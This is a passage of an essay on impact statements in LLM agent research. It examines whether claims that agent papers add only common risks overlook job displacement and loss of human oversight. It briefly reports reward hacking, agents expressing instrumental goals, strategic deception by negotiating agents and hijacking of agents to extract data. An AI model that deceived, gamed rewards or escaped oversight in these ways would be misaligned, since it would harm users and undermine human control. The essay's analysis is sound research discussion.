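# Impact statements in LLM agent and tool-use research: do gains in automation raise ethical concerns of their own?

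## What conferences ask authors of agent papers to say

An impact statement is the part of a machine-learning paper that describes how the work may affect society. It can be a short section at the end of the paper or an answer on a checklist submitted with it. Two of the field's main conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), ask for one in some form from everyone who submits, including the many researchers who now work on LLM agents, language models that carry out tasks through other software. Agent papers commonly answer that their method adds no risk beyond those that language models or agents already carry. Some critics think this answer leaves out the most obvious fact about agents, that they do work a person would otherwise do. Others doubt that a statement in each paper is the right way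 to address such concerns.

### Agents, tools and automation gains

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text, which is all it can do on its own. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop in which it chooses actions, carries them out through software and reads the results before choosing again. Tool use means calling outside software, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a payment service. The two usually go together, though a chatbot that looks up a single exchange rate uses a tool without being much of an agent.

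Suppose a clerk in an accounts department asks an agent to handle a supplier's invoice for 4,300 euros. The agent finds the invoice in the mailbox, then queries the purchasing database and finds an order for 3,400 euros. It opens the delivery note, which matches the order, and writes to the supplier for a corrected invoice. When that arrives two days later, the agent schedules the payment and files the documents. Each step depends on the result of the previous one. A chatbot could have explained how to check the invoice, but the clerk would still have had to do it.

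Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, write such a run as a sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, where each o is what the model reads at a step (an email, a database reply) and each a is what it does. In current agents the actions are themselves text, made up of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. The length of a run of n steps is therefore

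H = |a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|,

where |a| is the number of tokens in an action. A long run is slow and expensive, and much agent research is about shortening it or about getting more runs to end in success.

An automation gain is an increase in the work a system can finish without a person, or a fall in what that work costs. For example, a new method might let an agent close 75 of every 100 invoices without the clerk, where the old one closed 60, or close the same 60 for half the money.

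Huang and colleagues propose a method that saves money by shortening what agents write. Agents produce a lot of boilerplate, such as the fixed syntax for calling a tool. The method finds phrases that recur often and have predictable continuations, and gives each one a single new symbol. It then trains the model to behave as before while using the shorter notation. Search queries and numbers stay spelled out, because a tool call with the wrong query is useless. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the method reduced action tokens by 27.1 percent on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and scored 80.09 against 77.84 for ReAct, a standard way of running an agent. On Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites, the reduction was only 2.9 percent. These are single runs without error bars, so the small differences in score mean little, but the reduction on TriviaQA is typical of the gains that agent papers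 offer.

Such gains may cause displacement, which is the loss of jobs, hours or pay because a system does the work. The clerk's employer, for example, may need fewer clerks. They may also affect oversight, which is a person's ability to check, correct or stop what an agent does. For the clerk, oversight might mean seeing the payment before it leaves the bank.

### From statement to checklist, and back to a statement

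NeurIPS was the first conference to ask for impact statements. In its 2020 *Call For Papers*, the program chairs, who run the review process, told authors to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, covering both good and bad outcomes, which did not count towards the eight-page limit. The chairs also warned that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, for example if it reinforced unfair bias or its primary purpose was harm or injury.

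The compulsory separate section lasted one year. The next program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, reported in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The chairs made the question part of a checklist that also covers reproducibility, transparency and research ethics. Authors could now discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper, but only within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. The chairs promised to instruct reviewers to reward candour about harm and not to punish it.

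ICML adopted a separate impact statement three years after NeurIPS had dropped its own. In 2023, ICML gave authors guidelines modelled on the NeurIPS checklist, including a question about negative societal impacts. For the following year, the program chairs, Kolter, Heller and colleagues, set up an ethics review committee and made a statement compulsory (*ICML 2024*, 2023). They also supplied a short template statement for papers whose authors saw no ethical implications beyond those of machine learning in general.

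### ICML in 2026

ICML's 2026 rules require every paper to include a statement of its potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". The statement goes in its own section before the references and doesn't count toward the page limit.

Authors may copy a ready-made statement that the goal of their work is to advance machine learning and that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This is the text ICML offered in 2024, apart from capital letters and a missing "of".

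ICML allows the ready-made text only for papers whose impacts and implications "are those that are well established when advancing the field of machine learning". It also encourages authors to consider whether they have something to add, because the statement will be apparent if somebody later flags the paper. The condition concerns how familiar a consequence is, not how large it is, so a large consequence can meet it if it is also familiar.

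At ICML, a reviewer can raise an ethics flag to mark a submission for separate ethics review. So can an area chair, who supervises the reviewing of a batch of papers. An ethics review committee comments on flagged papers but cannot reject them. Only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and they reserve this for extreme cases. ICML has also begun to publish the original submission of each accepted paper alongside the final version, the reviews and the authors' replies, so if authors rewrite a thin impact statement after a complaint, both versions will be public.

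A separate ICML document, *Research Ethics*, explains which risks to flag. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated with the proposed methods, methodology, application, or data collection and usage", and must discuss them thoughtfully. They need not deal comprehensively with risks that arise from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". A better way of running agents is a very general-purpose method, but its use in offices is foreseeable and not very speculative, so this exception probably doesn't cover it.

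The document has six categories for flags:

- discrimination, bias and fairness
- inappropriate potential applications and impact
- responsible research practice
- privacy and security
- legal compliance
- research integrity

Two of the examples involve employment, but neither concerns job displacement. ICML mentions hiring algorithms as a case where fairness matters, and it reminds authors that European Union law bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces. A reviewer who wanted to flag an agent paper for its effect on jobs could try the category for inappropriate applications and impact, whose worked example is weapons. The reviewer could also tick "Other", which ICML adds to the review form's question about what expertise the ethics reviewer should have.

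On the same form, the two highest of the six overall scores are for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations", and incompletely addressed ones are among the listed reasons for a score of 2. An ordinary reviewer who thinks the authors have avoided an ethical question can therefore lower the score, whereas an ethics reviewer can only comment.

### NeurIPS in 2026

NeurIPS has kept the checklist and rejects without review any submission that lacks it. Authors answer each of its sixteen questions with yes, no or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. A "no" is generally not a reason for rejection. The final checklist is published with the paper.

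In Question 10, on broader impacts, authors must say whether the paper discusses both the positive and the negative effects the work may have on society. "N/A" is a strong claim, because it means the work has no societal impact, and authors who choose it must explain why. Those who think their work carries the same risks as everyone else's have good reason to answer "yes" and say so in the justification.

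In the guidance under the question, NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational and not tied to a particular application, but it asks authors to point out "a direct path to any negative applications". Its example is deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images or recordings of real people. Authors who improve the quality of generative models can legitimately point out that others could use the improvement to make deepfakes for disinformation, but those who develop a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not point out that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

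Agent papers fall on both sides of this example. The compression method of Huang and colleagues is much like the generic optimiser, since it makes an agent cheaper to run whatever its task. A paper that trained an agent to operate accounting software would be closer to the image generator. NeurIPS gives no test for how direct a path has to be, and many agent papers fall in between, testing a general method on shopping sites, code repositories or office programs.

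NeurIPS then asks authors to consider harm under three conditions. One is misuse, where a fraudster could use the invoice agent to send out thousands of false invoices. Another is when the technology is used as intended but gives an incorrect result, and here the agent could pay the wrong supplier. The third is when the technology is "being used as intended and functioning correctly", where the agent could pay every invoice correctly and the firm could cut the clerk's hours.

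This matters for automation because displacement does not fit the "direct path" wording well. Paying invoices is not a negative application, and if a clerk loses hours because an agent does it, the harm comes from a use that the authors would gladly advertise. An author who looked only for bad uses could honestly find none and stop, while one who followed all of the guidance would have to think about what happens when the method succeeds. However, NeurIPS asks authors to "consider" such harms and does not say they must write about all of them.

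Space is a smaller obstacle. The current *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) does not require a section called "broader impacts" and lets authors put the discussion anywhere in the paper, within the nine-page limit. The checklist does not count toward the limit, so authors can write a one-sentence justification there without using any of that space, but a paragraph in the main text leaves less room for experiments.

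### The NeurIPS Code of Ethics and ethics review

The handbook also contains the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which the conference adopted in April 2023. It asks authors to communicate the "known or anticipated consequences of research", and then names eight areas of particular concern:

- **Safety:** foreseeable situations in which people could use the technology to harm, injure or kill, including through side effects and misuse.
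- **Security:** the risk that applications open up vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents in the real world.
- **Discrimination:** uses that discriminate against people, exclude them or otherwise affect them badly, for example in access to healthcare, education or credit.
- **Surveillance:** the bulk collection and analysis of data about people, and the prediction of protected characteristics such as race or sexuality.
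- **Deception and harassment:** fraud, impersonation of public figures, interference in politics, hate speech and abuse.
- **Environment:** greenhouse gases, fossil fuel extraction and increased consumption.
- **Human rights:** illegal activity, and work that could deny people rights such as privacy, speech, health or liberty.
- **Bias and fairness:** biases in models or datasets against people of a certain gender, race or other protected characteristic.

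Employment is not among them. The full text of the Code mentions labour in two other places. A rule on fair wages protects research participants and the crowdworkers or contractors whom researchers hire for a project. A passage on legal compliance, near the end of a list of measures for reducing harm, requires authors who could not comply with the law because of human rights violations to supply additional information. It gives the "right to work and education" in brackets as one example of such rights. The Code's entry on human rights lists seven rights but does not include work.

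NeurIPS leaves room for authors to discuss job displacement. It describes its eight areas as being of "particular" concern, which allows for others, and the words "otherwise negatively impact people" in the entry on discrimination could cover almost anything. The general request for anticipated consequences is also broad enough to include displacement. But an author who works through the list will find a prompt about fossil fuels and none about jobs. The list has no separate entry for oversight either, although an agent that did damage because nobody could stop it would come under safety or security.

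The list also affects what reviewers can flag. An earlier version of the handbook, with the same Code, lets reviewers and area chairs flag submissions for "potential violations" of the Code of Ethics (NeurIPS, 2026). Little in the Code would support a flag that cited only job displacement. As at ICML, reviewers can also raise the concern without a flag. Their form includes a question on whether the authors have adequately addressed potential negative societal impact, and reviewers can suggest improvements there.

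Flagged papers go through a second round of review. For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS asked volunteers to review up to five papers each, mostly within two weeks in July. They advise the program committee on risks and recommend ways for the authors to reduce them. NeurIPS describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. The main committee still decides which papers to accept, and on rare occasions it has rejected papers for gross violations of the Code and invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

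Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*, an ethics reviewer treats a flag as a claim that an ethical concern exists and has to "validate or disprove" it. Ethics reviewers may add concerns that the first reviewers missed, but they generally see only flagged papers, so an agent paper with a one-line answer on impact will normally pass without any specialist reading that line. Outsiders can rarely follow what happens to flagged papers, since NeurIPS does not label them publicly and authors decide whether to release the ethics reviews of accepted papers.

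### The common-risk claim

These rules give agent researchers a good deal of freedom, and many use it to claim that their paper carries only risks already shared by LLMs or LLM agents in general. This may be called the common-risk claim. It needs a comparison class, meaning whatever the paper's risks are measured against, and researchers use three.

Some authors judge whether a risk is new by comparing their method with its base model. Huang and colleagues answered "yes" to question 10 and named lower energy use and wider access to agents as benefits. They identified no direct negative impacts beyond the risks of the underlying LLMs, which they called "inherited rather than introduced by our method". Other authors compare their paper with LLM progress in general, and count a risk as shared if any advance in language models would bring it. ICML's ready-made text uses a wider comparison, with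 machine learning as a whole. The last comparison is with existing LLM agents, where a risk counts as shared if agents already in use carry it.

Whether a risk counts as new can depend on the baseline. The invoice agent's ability to move money is a new risk compared with the base model, which cannot do so without tools, but not compared with agents that already have access to a payment service. Whether it is new compared with LLM progress in general depends on whether agents count as part of that progress.

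None of these comparisons directly measures added risk, which is the difference in expected harm with and without the paper. A method may pose the same kinds of risk as the methods it is compared with and still make some harm more frequent, because more people can afford to run the agent. It may also make no difference, because another group would have published much the same method a month later.

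## The case that an agent paper adds only the risks all LLM agents share

Researchers usually make the common-risk claim in a sentence or two, without explaining the reasoning. Different authors have supplied different parts of that reasoning, and together the parts make an argument that is better than the short statements suggest and deserves an answer.

### How researchers word the claim

Huang and colleagues, who use the base model as their comparison, make an especially strong version of this claim. They described all negative impacts as inherited, and wrote elsewhere on the checklist that their compression method raises "no privacy, fairness, or dual-use concerns". (Dual-use work can be put to both good and harmful ends.) They answered "N/A" to the question about safeguards because they were only adapting models that were already public.

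*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) compares its work with LLM progress in general. Its method, CARL, trains a model to call a tool only when it needs one, so that it uses a calculator for 347 × 28 but not for 2 + 2. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and whatever led to a reward is strengthened. When the only reward comes at the end of a run, a pointless search in a successful run gets the same credit as a useful one.

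CARL divides each run into segments. The model writes a tool call, notes down the useful part of the result and finally gives its answer. A second component, the critic, estimates at each boundary how likely the model is to finish with the right answer. If V(k) is the estimate at the start of segment k, that segment earns

A(k) = V(k+1) − V(k),

and the last segment, N, earns R − V(N), where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the estimate is 0.3 before a search, 0.7 once the results arrive and 0.6 after the model has made its notes, and that the answer is right. The search earns 0.4, the notes lose 0.1 and the answer earns 0.4. Training then encourages that search and discourages those notes, although both belong to the same successful run.

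On questions that the larger of the paper's two main models could answer from memory, CARL used tools 53 percent less often than the best rival method, and its accuracy was 9.8 points higher. Kumar and colleagues wrote that CARL would bring small models closer to large ones and save time, money and energy by skipping needless tool calls. They foresaw no harms beyond those "inherent to general LLM capability improvement, which is already widely studied".

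Other papers compare their work with existing agents. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) trains agents to make fewer invalid tool calls, since failed calls clutter the text that an agent works from later. It groups its work with "general methods for improving agent capabilities" and calls the direct societal risk limited, because the work involved only benchmarks and no deployment. *When Not to Imitate* (2026) gives agents a memory of reusable skills that takes account of where a skill stops applying. Its caution begins "As with any method that improves autonomous tool-use agents" and says that wider deployment may bring risks if someone connects agents to high-impact tools without permissions, logs or human approval. This moderate version of the claim accepts that better agents may be riskier, but treats the risk as belonging to the whole field.

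*A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (2025) is more direct about automation. It proposes LSL, a system for automating processes with LLMs, and acknowledges that such technology often leads to job replacement and deskilling, in which people lose their expertise in a task because they have stopped doing it. LSL is intended to draw on experts' knowledge rather than replace the experts, but the paper leaves ensuring this "up to the developer of the specific application".

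### The argument in steps

These statements point to an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The method is generic. It makes agents better or cheaper whatever people use them for.
2. It harms nobody until someone deploys an agent and decides what the agent may do.
3. The harms that could follow exist already, because agents exist already.
4. Repeating a list of familiar harms tells readers nothing.
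5. The paper therefore owes no separate discussion of them.

None of these authors sets out all five steps, and some would probably reject the last step, since they discuss harms. But defending a one-line impact statement requires an argument like this.

### Generic methods

*Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng et al., 2025) trains agents to simulate the results of several possible actions before choosing one. The same method improved results on a box-pushing puzzle, a text game about household chores and a simulated Android phone. Nothing in the method is specific to phones or to fraud. The two conferences' rules also reflect this idea by exempting generic methods.

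However, a method that helps with every task also helps with harmful ones. Yu and colleagues write that agents are "fundamentally task-agnostic", and that people could therefore use them for scams or for spreading false information.

A method with general uses can still have a specific effect. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) trains agents to explore unfamiliar environments, which could be useful almost anywhere. The paper describes its work as methodological and notes that it deploys no agents, but it also says that better exploration "may indirectly increase agent autonomy" and that agents better at discovering tools and rules could behave in unexpected ways. Raising these concerns did not require knowing who would use the method. Huang and colleagues could likewise have said that their method makes agents cheaper to run and then asked what people do with cheaper agents.

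### The deployer's decision

In *Factored Agents*, Roth, Hidey and colleagues (2025) split an agent into a large model that plans and a small model that has memorised the tools' formats and writes the calls to them. On a test in which agents handle requests from simulated shoppers, the best small model raised the success rate from 37 to 45 percent. Roth and colleagues note that people may use better tool-use models to automate unethical tools, and add, "Our work does not directly provide this access."

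This is true, and there is a good reason to leave much of the discussion to whoever provides the access. The manager who installs the invoice agent knows how large a payment it can make, whether the bank requires a second signature, and what will happen to the clerk. A researcher who tested the method on trivia questions knows none of this and would mostly guess wrong. *PhGPO* (2026), a paper on storing successful sequences of tool calls for agents to reuse, divides the work in this way. It presents its work as a training method, "not as a complete deployment framework", and advises deployers to use sandboxes (closed environments where mistakes do no damage), audit logs, lists of permitted tools and human confirmation of high-impact actions.

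The benefits that Huang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues list, like the harms, depend on somebody deciding to deploy their methods. If the deployer's choice makes the harms too remote to discuss, the benefits are too remote as well.

The paper can also influence the deployer's choice. Huang and colleagues open by complaining that slow and expensive inference "limits scalability, deployment, and real-time interaction". If cost keeps firms from deploying agents, a method that cuts it will lead some of them to deploy, though the decision is still the manager's.

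Researchers also know things about a method that a deployer doesn't. Huang and colleagues found that if they compressed too aggressively, the method could replace the search query with a symbol, and the search tool would then stop working. They prevent this with a filter that leaves unpredictable text unchanged, and they warn that an incorrect symbol is hard to undo once the model has learned it. This risk is small at the default settings, and they report it properly in the technical part of the paper. But it comes from the method and not the base model, so "inherited rather than introduced" is not quite right even for ordinary malfunctions.

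### Harms that exist already

A researcher writing about agents in 2026 has few new harms to report. The ethics statement in *SteP* (2023), a paper on agents that carry out tasks on websites, already covered spam, phishing, unauthorised access to data and the effect on employment.

The best defence I can offer for this step comes from a paper that isn't about improving agents.

 

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had LLM agents bargain with incomplete information and found potentially unethical behaviour such as strategic deception. It also fine-tuned some agents, but argued that because the fine-tuning methods were well known, "their publication does not pose any additional risks". That seems right, since a dishonest seller could already have used the same methods, and the paper warns everyone else about what bargaining agents may do.

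This defence is much less useful to people who publish a new method. Huang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both report that their methods outperform earlier ones, which is the reason to publish them. Researchers who claim that a method does something no earlier method could do cannot also defend it by saying that everyone already had that ability. They can still argue that the harms are old, but the new method might make them more common.

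### Repeating what everyone knows

There is plenty of evidence that repetition is uninformative. *Lean4Agent* (2026), which is about formally verifying what agents do, has a two-sentence impact statement. It says that the work provides a more reliable foundation for agents and that someone could use it "in reverse to cause harmful effects using LLM systems". In *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a benchmark for agents that create their own tools, the text under the heading "Impact Statement" is ICML's instructions to authors, apparently left over from the template, including the advice that for well-established impacts "substantial discussion is not required".

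Longer statements can be just as repetitive. Two typical examples are *ToolSearcher* (2026), which trains agents to pick the right tool from a very large collection, and *CIPO* (2026), which trains them to choose between single tools and ready-made routines. Both papers recommend that deployers restrict which tools an agent may use and have a person approve or supervise important actions. So do *The Cost of Failure*, *When Not to Imitate*, *PhGPO* and *Look Before You Leap*. Four of the six also recommend a sandbox or another constrained environment. The advice is sensible, but after reading one of these statements, a reader learns almost nothing from the other five.

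Some statements do contain something new, though, usually a sentence about what the particular method changes. CIPO, like the method of Huang and colleagues, turns recurring routines into single steps. CIPO warns that more effective agents "may execute longer or more complex action sequences", and that one wrong choice of tool can affect every call after it. That warning would be useful to the manager with the invoice agent, who might check the first step of a routine more carefully than the rest.

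*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) contains a better example. The paper tests whether an agent can replace itself on a large repetitive job by building something much cheaper to run. It makes the familiar point that "Cheaper automation could displace human work", but adds that its benchmark tracks how close these cheap replacements come to the quality of the best models, and that workers, employers and policymakers could use it as an early warning. *SteP* had said only that it was vital to consider employment.

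Step 4 is true of the familiar list but not of the sentence about the method. It therefore allows authors to leave out the list, but step 5 doesn't follow from it.

### The choice of comparison

The wording of Huang and colleagues' claim is also a problem, because taken literally it means that an agent running their method has no negative impacts beyond those of a language model. An agent can pay the wrong supplier, which a language model on its own cannot do. A model that only answers is therefore the wrong comparison for a method meant to let agents act using fewer resources.

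The survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025) predicts that agents will have a greater societal impact than LLMs alone, partly because they take less expertise to use and so attract more users. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, lists the move from tools that perceive to tools that act as one of five changes that amplify risk.

Huang and colleagues may have meant only that compression adds no risks to those of the agent they started with. That claim is more plausible, but it is about existing agents, and it isn't what they wrote.

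The comparison with LLM progress fits Kumar and colleagues' paper better. Their tools are a Wikipedia search and a Python interpreter, and the result is mostly a system that answers questions more accurately and at lower cost, so its likely harms look like those of a better language model. The phrase "already widely studied" is the weak part of their sentence, because people can study a harm for years without reducing it, and nearly any paper that improves a language model could use the same words.

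Existing agents are the fairest comparison for most agent papers. Authors already make this comparison in their experiments, where they report how many more tasks the new agent completes than the old one, or how much less it costs. An author who uses this comparison for the results and then says that the risks are the same as before needs to explain why the improvement doesn't affect those risks.

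Researchers can easily pick whichever comparison is most convenient. *I'm categorizing LLM as a productivity tool* (2024) reports interviews with human-computer interaction researchers about the ethics of using LLMs. One participant's team always claimed that its tool was "no more harmful than typical social media". This may well have been true, but the team had chosen the standard, and social media is not a very demanding one.

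### No new kind of risk, or no more risk

Much of the appeal of the common-risk claim comes from confusing the claim that a method adds no new *kind* of risk with the claim that it doesn't increase the *amount* of risk. Raising a speed limit introduces no new kind of accident, but the roads may still become less safe.

For most agent papers, it is roughly true that the paper adds no new kinds of risk. Fraud, wrong payments, leaked data and lost jobs were all possible before the paper appeared. ICML also requires only this claim of authors who use its ready-made text. The claim that the paper doesn't increase the amount of risk needs separate evidence, and the five steps of the argument provide none.

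*Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes ways to measure how reliably agents complete long tasks, and describes fewer silent failures, such as faulty code or corrupted documents, as a benefit. It also notes that more reliable agents "can complete longer, more consequential tasks with less human oversight". This is the intended use, and the paper acknowledges that it makes failures more serious when they occur.

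Suppose the invoice agent makes a mistake in one payment out of 20. The clerk will check every payment, and few mistakes will reach the bank. If a better method lowers the rate to one in 1,000, the clerk may reasonably stop checking, and the remaining mistakes will go through. The firm may still be better off, since the agent makes far fewer mistakes. The kind of risk is the same in both cases, so an author who considers only the kind of risk would miss that the clerk no longer catches the mistakes.

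### Are agents too weak to matter?

Some researchers have given a different reason for not dwelling on automation, which is that agents are not yet good enough to automate much. This was a fair description not long ago. *WebArena* (2023) tested agents on 812 tasks on working websites built for the study. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41 percent of the tasks, while people completed 78.24 percent.

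*VisualWebArena* (January 2024), a related benchmark for agents that also process images, says that agents could automate large portions of routine computer work, but that existing ones are "insufficient for even simple tasks (as shown in this paper)". It asks for careful thought about employment "if/when" people deploy agents in the real world. This postpones the question without dismissing it, which was reasonable at the time.

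Researchers were still reprinting the passage almost word for word in 2025, including "as shown in this paper", although agents could by then complete more than a third of WebArena's tasks. In *GEPA-Curator*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested an agent using an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on a different set of tasks on four of the WebArena sites. The agent completed about 73 percent of the tasks with instructions that the researchers had written by hand, and 84.5 percent after another model had repeatedly revised those instructions. These figures show that agents can handle many simple tasks on websites. Because the tasks differ, the figures don't measure progress since 2023, and they don't show that agents now do better than people.

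Agents are still poor at some things. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 76 model configurations on text-adventure games, in which the player types short commands and reads what happens. The models did well on games that researchers had generated for training and testing AI. But on 54 games written for people to enjoy, even the best agent earned less than 25 percent of the available points within 100 steps. The step limit partly explains the low scores, since a known solution takes 87 steps on average and more than 500 in some games, which leaves little room for exploring. The agents also made errors, such as repeating commands that had just failed.

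These results matter more for long tasks in unfamiliar surroundings than for the clerk, because an agent that can't finish a horror story may still be able to process invoices. The concern in *VisualWebArena* was with routine computer work, much of which agents can take over while remaining bad at other things. A weak agent can also do harm if a firm deploys it anyway, for example by paying the wrong supplier.

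The weakness of agents is an awkward defence for a paper that aims to make them stronger. At best it describes the agents that existed before the paper, and the authors hope their results will make that description out of date.

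## The case that greater automation must be addressed in its own right

Critics of the common-risk claim have two main reasons for treating automation separately. One is that people lose control as they hand work to an agent, which can make familiar risks worse. The other is that some people may lose their work or their skills because the agent does the job well, and no improvement to the agent will fix that.

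### Four characteristics of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, worked out an early version of the argument about control. They treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more it shows four characteristics, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal when nobody has spelled out the steps.
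- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or rest on predictions about the distant future.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system does all of this once given a topic, so the user no longer has to choose which papers are relevant, but also loses the ability to choose.

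The invoice agent has all four characteristics. The clerk tells it to handle an invoice without saying how, it sends the payment itself, it works towards closing the invoice, and it can write to the supplier and resume work two days later. If it only drafted the payment and left the clerk to send it, its impact would be less direct, but the other three characteristics would stay the same.

Agency in this sense is different from automation. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't count them as agents because their actions affect only the product they are making. A paper can therefore increase automation without increasing agency. Huang and colleagues' compression method makes an agent cheaper to run but leaves all four characteristics of agency roughly unchanged. Training an agent to explore unfamiliar environments, as *Look Before You Leap*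 does, increases its agency because it then needs fewer instructions.

Chan and colleagues discuss automation mainly as a motive for deploying more agentic systems. They expect firms that do so to make more profit than their competitors, because such systems need less human labour, almost by definition, and may find better solutions when they are not restricted to a known procedure. They cite an apparently confusing move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in the match it won against the champion Lee Sedol. They also mention military competition, scientific prestige and weak regulation, and note that agency can emerge from general improvements even if designers never intended it.

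### What follows from more agency

Some of the harms Chan and colleagues expect are systemic and delayed. A system can make many small decisions that each look harmless but together do damage. They cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have helped push up rents across the United States. An invoice agent could do something similar if it learned to pay every supplier on the last permitted day. One firm would save a few euros, but if thousands of firms used the same agent, small suppliers could run short of cash.

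They also expect people to lose collective power, meaning the ability to decide together how to run their communities. Institutions might delegate one function after another to agents, with each institution judging its own share of the risk too small to worry about. People would then struggle to understand the many automated decisions, let alone consent to them. Alternatively, power might become more concentrated among the people who build and fund the systems.

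Finally, they warn of harms that nobody has identified yet. Their main example is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for instance, drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An agent might also pursue things that are useful for almost any goal, such as money. They cite an experiment in which more reinforcement learning made a language model express such goals more often, but note that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

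Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to challenge the idea that developers fully control what their systems do, but they insist that this lack of control excuses nobody. They compare developers to an employer, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They would hold companies, developers and regulators accountable, and would also examine the incentives behind their actions. They don't say how much responsibility falls on someone who publishes a method, so their account doesn't settle the dispute over leaving risks to the deployer.

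There is fairly little evidence that harm rises with agency. Chan and colleagues were anticipating harms, and their available examples were mostly game-playing programs, recommendation algorithms and very early LLM agents. Some of the harms also need little agency, and they acknowledge that many of the harms people attribute to social media don't involve algorithms trained to act over long periods. Still, if agency comes in degrees, a new paper can give agents more of it, so the fact that agents already exist is a poor reason to stop thinking about risk.

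Job loss is not on their list of harms at all. Anyone who wants authors to discuss displacement needs a different argument.

### Ceding control by degrees

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument about control to more recent agents, many of them built on LLMs. Mitchell and colleagues claim that risks to people increase as users cede more control, and they distinguish five levels based on how much of a program the model controls.

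| Level | What the model decides | In the accounts department | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises an invoice | Person |
| Router | Which fixed path the program takes | Sorts invoices into "pay" and "query" | Person decides how each path works, system decides when to use it |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what input | Looks up the matching order | Person decides what gets done, system decides how |
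| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | Checks the invoice, writes to the supplier and pays | Person decides which functions exist, system decides which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own program for moving money and runs it | System |

Mitchell and colleagues consider how greater autonomy affects each of fourteen values. Some risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy, while others grow as autonomy increases. For nine of the values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security, they conclude that more autonomy means more risk. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they expect benefits as well as risks.

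Inaccuracy is a risk common to all LLM systems, but greater automation can make its consequences worse. LLMs produce false statements that look correct, and every system built on them inherits the problem. In a simple processor, the result is a false sentence that a reader can check. A system that calls tools may call the wrong one, and a multi-step agent may base its later actions on the mistake. An author could correctly attribute the error to the base model and still miss most of the damage, which depends on what the agent does next.

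Trust makes this worse. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is right most of the time. They also describe how one failure can lead to others. For example, someone who hijacks an agent could extract confidential information, then use it to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find more victims.

They discuss job loss under two of the values. Under assistiveness, they warn that replacing employees with agents would widen the divide between the people who create the technology and those who supplied its data, often without consent. Under equity, they write that a more autonomous agent becomes "closer to an artificial worker compared to a tool". But when they summarise the risks that rise with autonomy, they list errors, breaches of privacy and security, false information and loss of control, but not job loss.

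They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because they see many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, and call for reliable ways to override agents and to verify that they stay within their limits. As a warning, they cite a 1980 incident in which computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people found the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

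This is a good example of why oversight matters, but the computers involved had very little autonomy. The rest of the evidence is also weaker than the title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues judged the effect of autonomy by reviewing research, product descriptions, surveys and news articles. They did not measure how much harm systems at different levels of autonomy cause.

The levels are also an imperfect guide to danger. An agent that writes and runs a short script in a closed container with no internet access is fully autonomous by the table's description. The invoice agent, which can only use the payment tool its developers gave it, is one level lower, even though it can lose money. Elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude the script in the container. That definition is better,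 but it makes the constraints matter more than the level.

Most agent papers make a multi-step agent succeed more often or cost less, without moving it to another level of autonomy. For such a paper to increase risk in the way Mitchell and colleagues describe, somebody has to respond to the improvement by ceding more control. The profit motive makes this plausible, but it is an additional step that depends on the firm.

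### The argument from success

Agent researchers are trying to build agents that finish more work without a person. If they succeed, someone does less of that work. That person may lose hours, pay or a job, and may get worse at the task for lack of practice. These effects come from an agent working as intended and under human control, so making it safer or more accurate doesn't remove them.

A little arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose a firm receives N invoices a month. The agent closes a share q of them, the clerk needs m minutes to process each of the rest by hand, and checking one that the agent has closed takes c minutes. The clerk's time is then

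T = N × [(1 − q) × m + q × c].

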